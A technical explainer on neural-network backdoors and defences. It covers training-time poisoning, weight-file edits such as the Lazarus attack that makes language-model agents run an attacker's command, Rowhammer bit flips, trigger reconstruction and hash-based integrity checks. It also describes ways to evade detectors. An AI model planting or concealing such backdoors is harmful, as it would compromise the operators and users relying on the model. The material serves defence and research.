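# Backdoor defence under two threat models: models that arrive trojaned and clean models attacked while in use

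## What a backdoor is and when it can enter a model

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker. The network works as its owner expects on all other inputs. The pattern, called the trigger, can be a sticker on a road sign, a few bright pixels in a photograph or a phrase in a text. A model is called trojaned if it contains a backdoor and clean otherwise.

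A company that downloads a model from a public repository does not know the model's history, so it has to find or remove any backdoor before using it. A company that trained its own model and knows it to be clean still has to keep attackers from altering the deployed copy. Whether a defence built for one of these situations helps in the other depends largely on when the backdoor enters the model and what the defender already has at that point.

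### Definition and basic example

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes a picture $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on its weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts until the network labels most pictures correctly. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, define a backdoor attack by its result. The attacker has a function $B$ that adds the trigger to a picture, a target label $t$, and altered weights $\theta'$ such that, for any clean picture $x$ with right label $y$,

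$$f_{\theta'}(x) = y, \qquad f_{\theta'}(B(x)) = t.$$

The left-hand equation keeps the backdoor hidden, because a user who tests the model on ordinary pictures gets the right answers. The right-hand equation gives the attacker control. Real trojaned models satisfy both equations for most inputs but not all, so researchers use rates to describe them.

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Their trigger is a small patch pasted over part of the picture:

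$$B(x) = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m.$$

Here $p$ holds the patch, $m$ is a mask of the same size as the picture, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, the patch replaces it where the mask is 1, and values in between blend the two. In the simplest version, the mask is 1 at a single pixel in the bottom right corner and 0 everywhere else.

To plant the backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied some of the training pictures, added the patch, changed the labels to the attacker's choice and trained the network on the enlarged set. On handwritten digits, which the clean network classified with 99.5% accuracy, they tested all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the patched digits did not get the attacker's label. With road signs, a yellow square the size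 of a Post-it note caused the network to classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Four measures

Two rates describe a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which it gives the attacker's label. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write them as

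$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(B(x)) = t].$$

On a test set of 1,000 pictures, 100 in each of ten classes, a trojaned model that labels 940 correctly has a clean accuracy of 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to the 900 pictures that do not belong to class $t$. If the model labels 855 of these as $t$, the attack success rate is 95%. The tester leaves out the 100 pictures of class $t$ because a good clean model labels nearly all of them as $t$ with or without the trigger, so counting them would give a model with no backdoor a success rate of about 10%. Abbasi and colleagues' formula uses the whole test set, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which pictures each one counted.

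Two further rates describe a detector. The true-positive rate is the share of bad items that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good items that it flags. If a detector examines 100 trojaned and 100 clean models and flags 90 of the trojaned ones and 5 of the clean ones, its true-positive rate is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. The items can also be single inputs or blocks of weights, and the effect of a false positive depends on what is being examined. A 5% false-positive rate means rejecting one in twenty clean models when scanning downloads, but one in twenty legitimate requests when filtering inputs to a running service.

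The chance that a detector's alarm is correct depends on how common bad items are, as well as on the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates. Yu and colleagues report a true-positive rate of 97.17% and a false-positive rate of 0.95% for their detector, on a benchmark with more than 5,000 trojaned models. In a repository of 10,000 models, 10 of them trojaned, a detector with those rates would flag about 10 trojaned models and 95 clean ones, so about nine in ten alarms would be false.

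### From training data to a running service

A backdoor can enter a model earliest through the training data. Anyone who can add examples to the data set can try to poison it, without access to the training code or the weights. The poisoning rate is the share of examples that are poisoned, so 500 in 50,000 is 1%. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, the attack still worked when only 10% of the training images were patched. A person looking through the data may notice poisoned examples by their wrong labels, so some attackers keep the correct labels and subtly alter the images instead.

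An attacker who runs the training has far more freedom. In *BadNets*, the attacker is a contractor hired to train the user's network. The user chooses the architecture and accepts the trained weights if they are accurate enough on a private test set. Before returning the weights, the contractor can add training data, change the learning algorithm's settings or set the weights by hand. Abbasi and colleagues note that when several parties train a model jointly by sending in weight updates, a single malicious participant can insert a backdoor into the shared model.

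The owner then saves the finished weights in a file, called a checkpoint, and may publish it for others to download. An attacker at this stage needs only an account on the repository, or the means to change somebody else's listing. Users often retrain a downloaded model for their own task, but this does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues took their trojaned network for American road signs and retrained it on Swedish ones, the backdoor weakened but survived. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The accuracy of a network retrained from a clean original fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

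Files can also change in storage or on the way to the user. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-trained networks. An attacker could have edited its public wiki to point to another file, broken into the server that held the weights, or swapped the file in transit where the connection was unencrypted. Users could detect a swap in storage or transit by computing the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and comparing it with the published one. But 22 listings gave no hash, and one popular model did not match its published hash. The owner had probably forgotten to update the entry, but none of the 24 comments on that model mentioned the mismatch.

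An operator loads the checkpoint from disk into the memory of a processor or graphics card, where the weights normally stay unchanged while the service runs. An intruder with administrator rights could overwrite them directly. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) describes a weaker attacker, a customer of the same cloud provider whose programs happen to run on the same physical machine and who changes the weights by disturbing the memory hardware. To plant a working backdoor this way, the attacker in *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also needs to know the model's weights, which is realistic when the model is public. The file on disk stays intact, so any check made before loading still passes.

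Once the service is in use, the attacker only has to submit an input containing the trigger or, for road signs, put up a sticker. Abbasi and colleagues count this as another injection stage because some attackers compute a new trigger for each input. But most of these attacks still require the model to contain the backdoor already.

A defender's options depend on whether the backdoor enters before or after the model is loaded into memory. A user who receives a model trojaned in training or before publication may never have had a clean version to compare it with. An operator who loads a clean model can keep the original weights, or a hash of them, as a reference where the attacker cannot change it.

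### How a weight is stored as bits

An attacker who works on memory changes bits, and the effect of one changed bit depends on the number format. Many deployed models use 8-bit integers. The computer stores a whole number $v$ between −128 and 127 for each weight, together with a step size $\Delta$ that many weights share, and the weight is $v\Delta$. With bits $b_7$ to $b_0$,

$$w = \left(-2^7 b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i\right)\Delta.$$

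If the step size is 0.01 and the weight is 0.05, then $v = 5$, or 00000101 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit gives 4 and a weight of 0.04, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit subtracts 128 and changes the weight to −1.23, about 25 times as large and of the opposite sign. A small change can take more flips than a large one. In the 4-bit version of the format, as *DeepNcode* (2024) points out, going from 7 to 6 takes one flip, while going from −7 to −6 takes two.

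The 32-bit floating-point format covers a far wider range. It has one bit for the sign $s$, eight for an exponent $E$ and 23 for a fraction $F$, and outside a few special cases the value is

$$w = (-1)^s \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{2^{23}}\right) \times 2^{E-127}.$$

Hong and colleagues give the example of 0.15625, which is $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$. In 32-bit floating point, flipping its lowest fraction bit changes it by about 0.000000015, while flipping its highest exponent bit turns it into $1.25 \times 2^{125}$, roughly 5 followed by 37 zeros. The highest exponent bit is 0 in any ordinary weight smaller than 1 in size, so flipping it multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps.

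Hong and colleagues flipped single bits in 19 image classifiers. On average, about half of the weights had at least one bit whose flip reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and every model had a weight whose corruption reduced it by over 90%. On the digit task, low-precision formats reduced the share of weights with such a bit from 50% to 1–2%. An operator would notice these losses in accuracy. A backdoor requires flips that raise the attack success rate while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged, so the attacker has to choose the bits carefully. Roy and colleagues list earlier attacks on small image classifiers that needed between 1 and 84 flips.

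### Rowhammer

Rowhammer is a way of deliberately flipping bits in a computer's main memory, DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and because their charge leaks away, the hardware has to refresh every row many times a second. Repeatedly opening and closing one row disturbs the rows beside it, and if their cells lose enough charge before the next refresh, some of the bits flip. A program can therefore alter data it has no permission to write just by repeatedly reading its own. The researchers who described the effect in 2014 found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, according to their summary in *RowHammer* (2016). A cell that has flipped once will very probably flip again under the same treatment. However, only some cells are weak, and which ones differs from chip to chip, so an attacker cannot flip any bit they choose.

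Newer chips are more vulnerable. *Fundamentally Understanding and Solving RowHammer* (Mutlu, Olgun and Yağlıkcı, 2022) reports that the number of activations needed for a first bit flip fell from 139,000 in 2014, with one neighbouring row hammered, to 4,800 in 2020, with both. Manufacturers built in a countermeasure that refreshes the neighbours of busy rows, but researchers bypassed it on all 40 modules they tested of one common type. Many neural networks run on graphics cards, which have their own memory chips. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of Rowhammer on NVIDIA graphics cards, and the flips cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%.

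### Hashes, checksums and error-correcting memory

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file changes the string completely, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same string. SHA-1, the function used in the Model Zoo, no longer meets that standard, but SHA-256 does. A matching hash therefore proves that the weights are the ones the publisher hashed, but they may still be trojaned, since an attacker can publish a trojaned model with its correct hash. Computing the hash requires reading every weight, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed but doesn't repair it.

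A checksum is a weaker fingerprint that takes less computation, and it is often just a sum. Suppose four stored weights are 5, −3, 7 and 2, which add up to 11. If a bit flip turns the 5 into −123, the sum drops to −117 and the check detects the change. If one flip turns the 5 into 4 and another turns the 2 into 3, the sum is still 11 and the check passes. Checksums therefore catch accidental changes well, but an attacker who knows the rule can look for changes that cancel out. *RADAR* (2021), a defence for weights in memory, reduces the sum of each group of weights to two bits, few enough to keep in secure memory on the chip, and masks and interleaves the weights to make cancelling harder. Repairing the damage also requires a second copy of the model. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) describes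 combining checksums with a second copy as highly effective, but says it needs too much memory and computation for the small embedded devices studied.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few extra bits with each block of data, and the hardware uses them to check the block at every read. The usual code can correct any single flipped bit in a block and detect, but not correct, any two. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the block to a wrong value without raising an alarm. ECC also doesn't protect against an intruder who writes to memory in the ordinary way, because the hardware computes new check bits for every write.

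Until this year, switching on ECC stopped every known Rowhammer attack on graphics cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested four NVIDIA workstation models with ECC off and found 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within single blocks, most of them on one card. On another card, with ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error disabled the card until it was reset, and some corrupted data still reached running programs. They used the attack to take control of the system and did not plant a backdoor in a model, but the same memory holds the model's weights. NVIDIA still recommends ECC. In August, OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among researchers, passed on NVIDIA's guidance with the warning that ECC alone is not a complete mitigation.

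## The two threat models, assumption by assumption

A threat model lists what an attacker can do and what a defender can use. Most backdoor research assumes either a model of unknown history or a clean model attacked while in use. The assumptions are easier to compare if we write each situation as a game, with an order of moves and a rule for winning.

### Two games

In the unknown-model game, the attacker moves first, choosing a trigger, a target output and altered weights that respond to the trigger. The defender then receives either these weights or clean ones and has to accept or reject them. The true-positive and false-positive rates measure the defender's performance.

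The defender does not know the trigger or the target and has no clean original for comparison. Some defenders try to repair a suspect model instead of rejecting it. The repair succeeds if the attack success rate falls to about that of a clean model while clean accuracy stays the same.

The game is hard because a model counts as trojaned if any trigger works on it. To rule out a backdoor by testing, a defender would have to try every possible trigger, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-item phrases. Detectors therefore look for indirect signs in the weights or in the model's responses. For example, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research towards a scanner for language models whose weights anyone can download.

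In the clean-model game, the defender moves first. At time 0 the defender loads trusted weights $\theta_0$ into memory and keeps a reference copy. The attacker changes the weights in memory at a moment of the attacker's choosing. If $\theta_s$ stands for the weights in memory at time $s$ and $H$ for a hash function, the defender's test is

$$H(\theta_s) = H(\theta_0).$$

This test does not involve a trigger and fails after any change to the weights, whether the change plants a backdoor, ruins the model's accuracy or has no noticeable effect. When it fails, the defender copies the original weights back, and succeeds if this happens before the attacker uses the backdoor to do harm.

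The unknown-model defender has to judge how a model behaves on inputs that nobody has listed, while the clean-model defender only has to check whether the current weights match a reference copy. A computer can do this exactly by reading each weight once. The engineering is still difficult, because the defender has to read billions of weights often enough without slowing the service, and keep the reference copy and the checking program out of the attacker's reach.

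Both games concern only the model's weights. An attacker could also change the code that runs the model, which The Hacker News (2026) lists as a separate kind of tampering. A check on the weights would miss such a change.

### The assumptions side by side

| | Unknown-model game | Clean-model game |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before the defender receives the model | After the defender has loaded a clean model |
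| Attacker's access | Training data, training process or weight file | Memory holding the weights, by direct writing or by Rowhammer |
| Attacker's knowledge of the model | From very little (data poisoning) to everything (a training contractor) | Usually all the weights and their number format |
| Weights the attacker can change | All of them | Few by Rowhammer, any number with administrator rights |
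| What the defender trusts | Own computers and own test data | Original weights, reference copy and checking program |
| Reference copy | None | Original weights or their hash |
| Clean data | Usually a small set | None needed to compare weights |
| Compute | Hours on a separate machine, if the defender can afford them | What the running service can spare |
| Deadline | Before deployment, on the defender's schedule | Before the attacker exploits the change |
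| Success | Correct verdict, or a repaired model that keeps its accuracy | Harmful changes found and undone in time |

The attackers in the two threat models often know a similar amount about the model. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes Targeted Bit Trojan, which plants a backdoor in a deployed image classifier by flipping bits in memory. It assumes the attacker knows every weight, the network's structure and the number format, but not the training data or training settings. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacker also has 128 test pictures. The contractor in *BadNets* knows all this and the training data too.

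The number of weights that change differs far more. Rakin and colleagues compared three attacks on the same type of image classifier. Their own attack changed 150 weights, an earlier one that retrains selected neurons changed 5,120, and BadNets, which retrains the whole network, changed 11 million. They treat a low number as a sign of stealth, and they divide by it in the score they use to compare attacks.

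But the number of changed weights is a poor guide to whether a defender will find the backdoor. Without a reference copy, a defender cannot count the changes and can only check whether the weights or the behaviour look unusual. With a hash of the original, a defender detects one changed weight as surely as 11 million. A low number helps the attacker mainly because there are fewer flips to produce. It also helps against a defender who saves time by checking only a sample. Checking a random 1% of the weights would miss all 150 changes about 22% of the time, but would almost never miss all 5,120.

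A false alarm also does more harm when the defender is checking a downloaded model for a trojan than when they are monitoring a clean model in use. A defender who wrongly rejects a downloaded model loses a usable model, or spends hours investigating it. When a check on a running model finds a harmless bit flip, the defender only has to copy the right value back, and the alarm was correct in the sense that the weight had changed. The operator of a clean model can therefore react to every mismatch.

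Each defender trusts something that the other has to doubt. The clean-model defender trusts the original weights. If somebody trojaned them during training, the reference copy also contains the backdoor, and the weight-integrity check will restore the backdoor whenever a stray bit flip damages it. The unknown-model defender trusts the computer to run the same weights for users that passed inspection.

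### The gap between checking and use

A check covers only the copy of the weights that it reads, at the moment it reads them. Security engineers call the interval between checking something and using it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose an operator scans a model file at 9:00, finds no backdoor and loads the model at 10:00. At 14:00 an attacker flips bits in the loaded copy in memory, and at 14:05 the first input with the trigger arrives. At 20:00 an auditor scans the file from disk on another machine and also finds no backdoor. Both scans were correct about the file, but the service had been running a trojaned model since 14:00.

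Rakin and colleagues discuss several defences that look for a backdoor in a model or try to remove it, and point out that all of them run before the model starts serving users. An attacker who waits until then can ignore these defences, so Rakin and colleagues call their attack "practically immune to all the proposed defenses". They also argue that repeating such defences continuously at run time would take too many resources, but they did not measure how many, and they did not run any of the detectors on the altered weights.

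The auditor's mistake at 20:00 matches a point Roy and colleagues make about ROBBIN, their Rowhammer attack. Its bit flips exist only in memory, and the service never writes them back to disk, so an audit that reloads the model from disk inspects a clean copy. Roy and colleagues are more careful than Rakin and colleagues about what this implies, saying that somebody still has to evaluate whether monitoring the live model would expose the backdoor.

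These arguments show that a scan can run at the wrong time or on the wrong copy, but not that a scan of the altered weights in memory would fail. After the bit flips, the model in memory is trojaned in the ordinary sense. For a detector that works from weights or responses, the same weights would give the same result whether training or Rowhammer produced them. The detector might still miss the backdoor, for instance because bit flips leave different traces from training, and only an experiment on the altered weights can show whether it does.

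An operator who can read the weights in memory could copy them to a separate machine and scan them there. This is useful mainly when nobody kept the original weights, or when the operator suspects that the original itself contains a backdoor. Otherwise, comparing the weights in memory with a reference copy is usually faster and shows definitively whether they have changed, whereas a scan gives only a probable answer.

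Reloading destroys the evidence, but it also removes the backdoor, so the attacker has to start again. Reloading or checking the weights at regular intervals therefore limits how long the attacker can use the backdoor. If a service answers 50 requests a second, checks its weights every ten minutes and needs one minute to restore them, an attacker who strikes just after a check gets at most eleven minutes, or 33,000 requests. An attacker who does not know the schedule and strikes at a random moment gets about six minutes on average. That may be short enough for a photo-sorting program, but too long for a car, where a single misread stop sign can be too many.

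### Two meanings of "run-time defence"

Researchers use "run-time defence" for two kinds of work that have little in common except that both take place while the model is in use. In much of the literature on trojans, it means input screening. The defender suspects that the model contains a backdoor but cannot or will not replace the model, so they examine every input for signs of a trigger. STRIP, one of the defences that Roy and colleagues mention, is an example. In the literature on bit-flip attacks, the phrase usually means protecting the weights of a model that was clean when it was loaded. RADAR, which uses small checksums for groups of weights, is an example.

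Suppose a car's image classifier acquired the stop-sign backdoor from *BadNets* in training, so it misreads a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and the manufacturer stored a hash of the finished weights. A weight-integrity check passes every time because the weights never change, but an input screen might notice the square. If the classifier was instead clean and an attacker flips bits in its weights while the car is running, the integrity check can find the change before any sign with a yellow square appears, while the input screen has nothing to detect until then.

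Rakin and colleagues' claim that existing defences cannot work at run time is therefore too broad if it includes input screening. A screen that examines each input keeps running after the bit flips, so the attacker has no gap between check and use to exploit. Whether the screen recognises the attacker's trigger must again be tested by experiment.

It is clearer to name the state of the model at deployment and the time at which the defence works. That gives four combinations:

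| State at deployment | Defence before deployment | Defence at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | Model inspection, backdoor removal | Input screening |
| Clean | Hardening, storing a reference copy | Weight-integrity checks and repair |

A defender who downloads a model does not know which row applies, and uses model inspection to find out. Inspection does not make a clean model any harder to attack later. Hardening changes a clean model so that bit flips do less harm or are harder to make.

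The table lists each defence under the situation it was designed for, but some are also useful in the other. An operator of a clean model can add input screening in case the weight check fails. An operator who has repaired a trojaned model can store a reference copy of the repaired weights and use it to protect them from then on. But a weight-integrity check can't help against a backdoor that was already present when the operator made the reference copy.

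### One altered file, two defenders

Lazarus, an attack by Microsoft researchers (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*), shows how much backdoor defence depends on the reference copy. It targets AI agents, which are language models connected to a program that carries out the commands they write. A backdoored agent can do more than give a wrong label. If it writes one short command that downloads and runs a script, the attacker can do anything on the machine that the agent has permission to do.

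The attacker in their threat model changes the weight file before deployment and has no influence over the victim's computer or instructions. The attack does not require training the whole model. It edits neurons in the final block of the network, where a language model turns its internal summary of the text so far, a vector $h$, into a choice of the next token, a word or word fragment. Each neuron has three weight vectors. The "gate" $w^g$ and the "up" vector $w^u$ determine how strongly the neuron responds to $h$, and the "down" vector $w^d$ determines what it adds to the output. The strength of the response is

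$$a(h) = \mathrm{silu}(w^g \cdot h)\,(w^u \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the neuron contributes $a(h)\,w^d$.

Zeng and colleagues first look for dormant neurons, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. They then assign one dormant neuron to each token of the command. They choose each neuron's gate vector so that $w^g \cdot h$ is large and positive when the trigger and the command's earlier tokens are present, and strongly negative otherwise. In the basic version, the gate and up vectors are equal, and the neuron's response is about 100 when their product with $h$ is 10 and about 0.005 when it is −10. Each neuron's down vector pushes the output towards its assigned token, so the neurons fire one after another and produce the command. An optional round of training, limited to the edited neurons, reduces side effects on ordinary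 text.

The number of neurons the attack needs depends mostly on the length of the command. The main experiments, which used a harmless test command, changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the final block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and six in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a ten-neuron demonstration on the Nemotron model, in which a "connection refused" error made the agent download and run a script. That command was probably longer than the test command. A variant that had to write one command in the formats of many different agents used 60 neurons. Press reports differ on the number needed. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* gives "fewer than 10", while ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create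 AI ‘sleeper agents’* gives ten.

The edited models do fairly well on ordinary tests. With 23 recorded examples, the attack made the Nemotron model predict the whole command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases, and never in cases without the trigger. On the Qwen model, with a trigger string that turned up during the agent's work, the attack succeeded in 51% of cases with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. These figures come from the models' predictions on recorded text. When the Nemotron model wrote freely, after training on the full data, the attack still succeeded in about 99% of cases, but the command also appeared in about 3 of 2,169 cases without the trigger. On a benchmark of 88 command-line tasks, the clean Qwen model solved 41 and two edited versions solved 37 each, a difference that would not make a user suspicious unless they had seen the clean model's score.

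Suppose two companies receive the same edited Nemotron file. One of them has the original weights from the developer and expects the file to be identical. It computes the hash of each, finds that they differ and subtracts one set of weights from the other. The difference is zero everywhere except in 21 vectors, three for each of the seven neurons. The company can discard the file and use the original without knowing what the edit does. It would have caught the edit whether the trigger was the sentence "This task is for Livia." or an everyday string such as "yml". Zeng and colleagues used both kinds of trigger in their experiments.

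The other company has only the edited file, so it has to judge whether the weights look suspicious. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for this situation that measures five features of the final block, including whether some neuron has an unusually long down vector, whether that neuron's gate and up vectors point the same way, and whether its down vector points towards a single token. Each feature alone caught between 71% and 86% of the edited models and wrongly flagged between 10% and 45% of the clean ones. Together they caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

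Those rates may be too favourable. The test included only 31 clean models, so the false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. The edited models were also similar to those used to build the detector, since all were variants of the same three models, altered by the same attack with different settings. Zeng and colleagues say that tests on other kinds of edit are still needed.

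They also asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the files without a reference copy, with two hours for each file. Astra identified 83 of 114 edited models and wrongly flagged only one of 103 clean ones, but it reached no decision on the other 102 clean models, so the company could use it to raise an alarm but not to approve a download. Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 clean models and identified 64 edited ones, but it declared another 47 edited models clean. About a third of the 143 models it approved therefore contained the backdoor. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons, but its instructions happened to name one of them as an example, and a separate audit of the clean model wrongly reported tampering.

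Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of the paper, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. In ITPro's report, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that nobody had given detection rates or false-positive rates for AI auditors. The paper does give these rates, but his other objection still holds. Catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an edit that an attacker designed to evade it.

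Many real downloads fall between these two cases. Zeng and colleagues note that users often choose a version that somebody has retrained for a task, compressed to a smaller number format or merged with another model. A clean copy of that exact file may never have existed. The user can compare it with the model it was made from, as Microsoft recommends, but most or all of the weights will differ for legitimate reasons. Zeng and colleagues expect ordinary retraining to change many weights a little, and a Lazarus edit to change a few vectors a lot. This is reasonable for the attack as they built it, but they measured detection rates only for methods that use no reference model.

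An attacker who knows about this comparison could try to spread the command over more neurons. Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on how large the weights of the most conspicuous edited neuron must be. For a fixed effect on the output, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so it is a tenth as large with 70 neurons as with seven. They caution that this doesn't prove that real edits would become harder to detect. But it does mean that a defender who compares the model with a related one must still make a judgement, with true and false positives, as in the unknown-model game. The defender can simply check whether two models are equal only when one of them is the original of the same file.

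Even then, the original has to be clean. Zeng and colleagues also consider an employee who edits the weights inside the company that develops the model. If that happens before the company signs and publishes the file, every user's copy will match the reference and contain the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues add that the file also needs integrity checks after receipt, since somebody may alter it later.

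The same edit could in principle reach a clean model that is already in use. Rowhammer would be poorly suited to it because the edit changes too many weights. The 21 vectors of seven neurons contain 86,016 weights if each vector has 4,096 entries, a common size for a model with eight billion weights. Roy and colleagues report at most 3,409 bit flips for any attack they tested. An intruder with administrator rights could instead write the new values directly into memory. A fresh scan of the file on disk would then find nothing, but comparing the memory with the reference copy would reveal the 21 changed vectors.

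## Finding a backdoor in a model of unknown history

A defender without a reference copy has to rely on indirect signs of a backdoor. This requires a hypothesis about how trojaned models differ from clean ones and a way to measure the difference.

A detector finds only backdoors that match its designers' assumptions, so its detection rate on one kind of backdoor doesn't reliably predict its rate on other kinds.

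### Reconstructing the trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's label. To make a clean classifier label every picture a stop sign, an attacker would have to change a large part of each picture, but if the classifier has a stop-sign backdoor, a patch of a few pixels is enough. Let $\delta_t$ be the size of the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign label $t$ to pictures of all other classes. If the attacker's trigger $T$ targets $t$, then $\delta_t \le |T|$, because the trigger is itself such a patch. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so $\delta_t$ should be much smaller for the attacker's label than for any other.

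The defender does not know the target, so the method tries every label in turn. For each label $t$ it searches for a mask $m$ and a patch $p$, combined with the picture as in the BadNets formula for $B(x)$, that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(f(B(x)),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{ij}.$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean pictures, and the loss $\ell$ is large when the classifier does not choose $t$. The second term adds up the mask's values, so it grows with the number of pixels covered. The search improves $m$ and $p$ in small steps and adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that the patch stays small but still makes the classifier choose $t$ on more than 99% of the pictures.

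This gives one patch size $s_t$ for each label. The method then checks whether any label's patch is unusually small, using an anomaly index based on medians, which a single extreme value hardly affects:

$$\text{index}_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_i\,|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The method flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose the ten labels of a digit classifier need patches of 16, 52, 55, 58, 60, 63, 65, 68, 72 and 75 pixels. The median is 61.5 and the median distance from it is 6.5, so the first label has an index of $45.5 / 9.64 \approx 4.7$. The next highest index is about 1.4. The defender concludes that the model is trojaned, and now has a likely target label and a working trigger.

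Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned image classifiers, four made with BadNets and two with a later attack that designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. All six had an index above 3, and the clean originals stayed below 2. But two of the trojaned models came from the same original, so the test included only five clean models. A detector that wrongly flags a third of clean models would still flag none of the five about 13% of the time.

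The method was less precise about which label the attacker had chosen. In a trojaned face classifier with 1,283 labels, it flagged the right one and 23 others. A threshold of 2 is loose for a model with many labels, because if patch sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 labels would fall that far below the median by chance. Wang and colleagues do not see the extra labels as a problem, because those labels are easier to reach than the rest.

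The reconstructed patches all worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they did not always resemble the attacker's trigger. For the digit classifier, the search found a patch of about 12 pixels, while the original had 16. For one of the neuron-based attacks, the original covered 3,481 pixels and the reconstruction covered about 311, in a different part of the picture. These differences do not weaken the detection result, because a detector only has to find some small patch that works.

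Searching every label of the face classifier took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per label, and a full search of the largest models could take 17 days. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones cut the face classifier's search to 1.3 hours.

The method also requires the attacker's trigger to be small and to work on pictures of every class. Most labels must have no backdoor, or the median would no longer describe a clean label. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid detection by restricting the trigger to certain classes of input. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture would also be harder to detect, because the method measures a trigger's size by the area it covers.

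Backdoors are even harder to find in language models because, unlike a classifier with its fixed list of labels, a language model can output any sequence of tokens from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000. Even at 14.6 seconds per token, searching 32,000 single tokens would take more than five days, and the attacker's output is usually longer than one token.

### Classifiers trained on other models

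Another approach is to collect many clean and trojaned models and train a second classifier to tell them apart. The defender does not have to specify in advance how they differ, and assumes only that an unknown trojaned model will resemble the trojaned models in the collection more than the clean ones.

The best-known method of this kind is MNTD. To set it up for CIFAR-10, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026, *BadBone*) trained 200 clean classifiers and 200 trojaned ones, varying the trigger so that the detector would not learn just one pattern. They then trained 50 detectors on features of these 400 models. Each detector scores a new model and counts it as trojaned if the score is above zero. The larger the share of detectors that count it as trojaned, the more suspicious the model is.

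Once the detectors exist, checking another model is quick. Making the collection is the expensive part, and it is feasible for small image classifiers but not for language models with billions of weights. A defender could save money by making many trojaned variants of a few base models, as Zeng and colleagues did for Lazarus, but this carries the same risk that the measured detection rates are too favourable.

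### Tests that need no clean data

Neural Cleanse requires clean pictures of the kind the model was trained on. A user may not have any, for instance if the model was trained on medical scans that the publisher cannot share. Data-free tests avoid this requirement in two main ways.

The defender can measure the weights without running the model, as the five-feature detector for Lazarus does. Such a test is fast, but the defender must know what is normal for the architecture, and the test is designed to detect traces of a particular method of planting backdoors.

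Alternatively, the defender can use the model itself to produce the missing inputs. With an image classifier, the defender can start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the classifier assigns a given label with high confidence. The resulting pictures may look little like real ones, so a patch that works on them may not work on photographs. A language model is much better suited to this approach because it writes readable text and sometimes repeats passages from its training data.

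### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The scanner that Microsoft presented in February 2026 uses a model's tendency to repeat its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a language model strongly memorises the examples that planted its backdoor. If so, the defender may not need to search all possible phrases for the trigger, because the model may write it out. The scanner needs only the model's files and a few general prompts, and it does not train or change the model.

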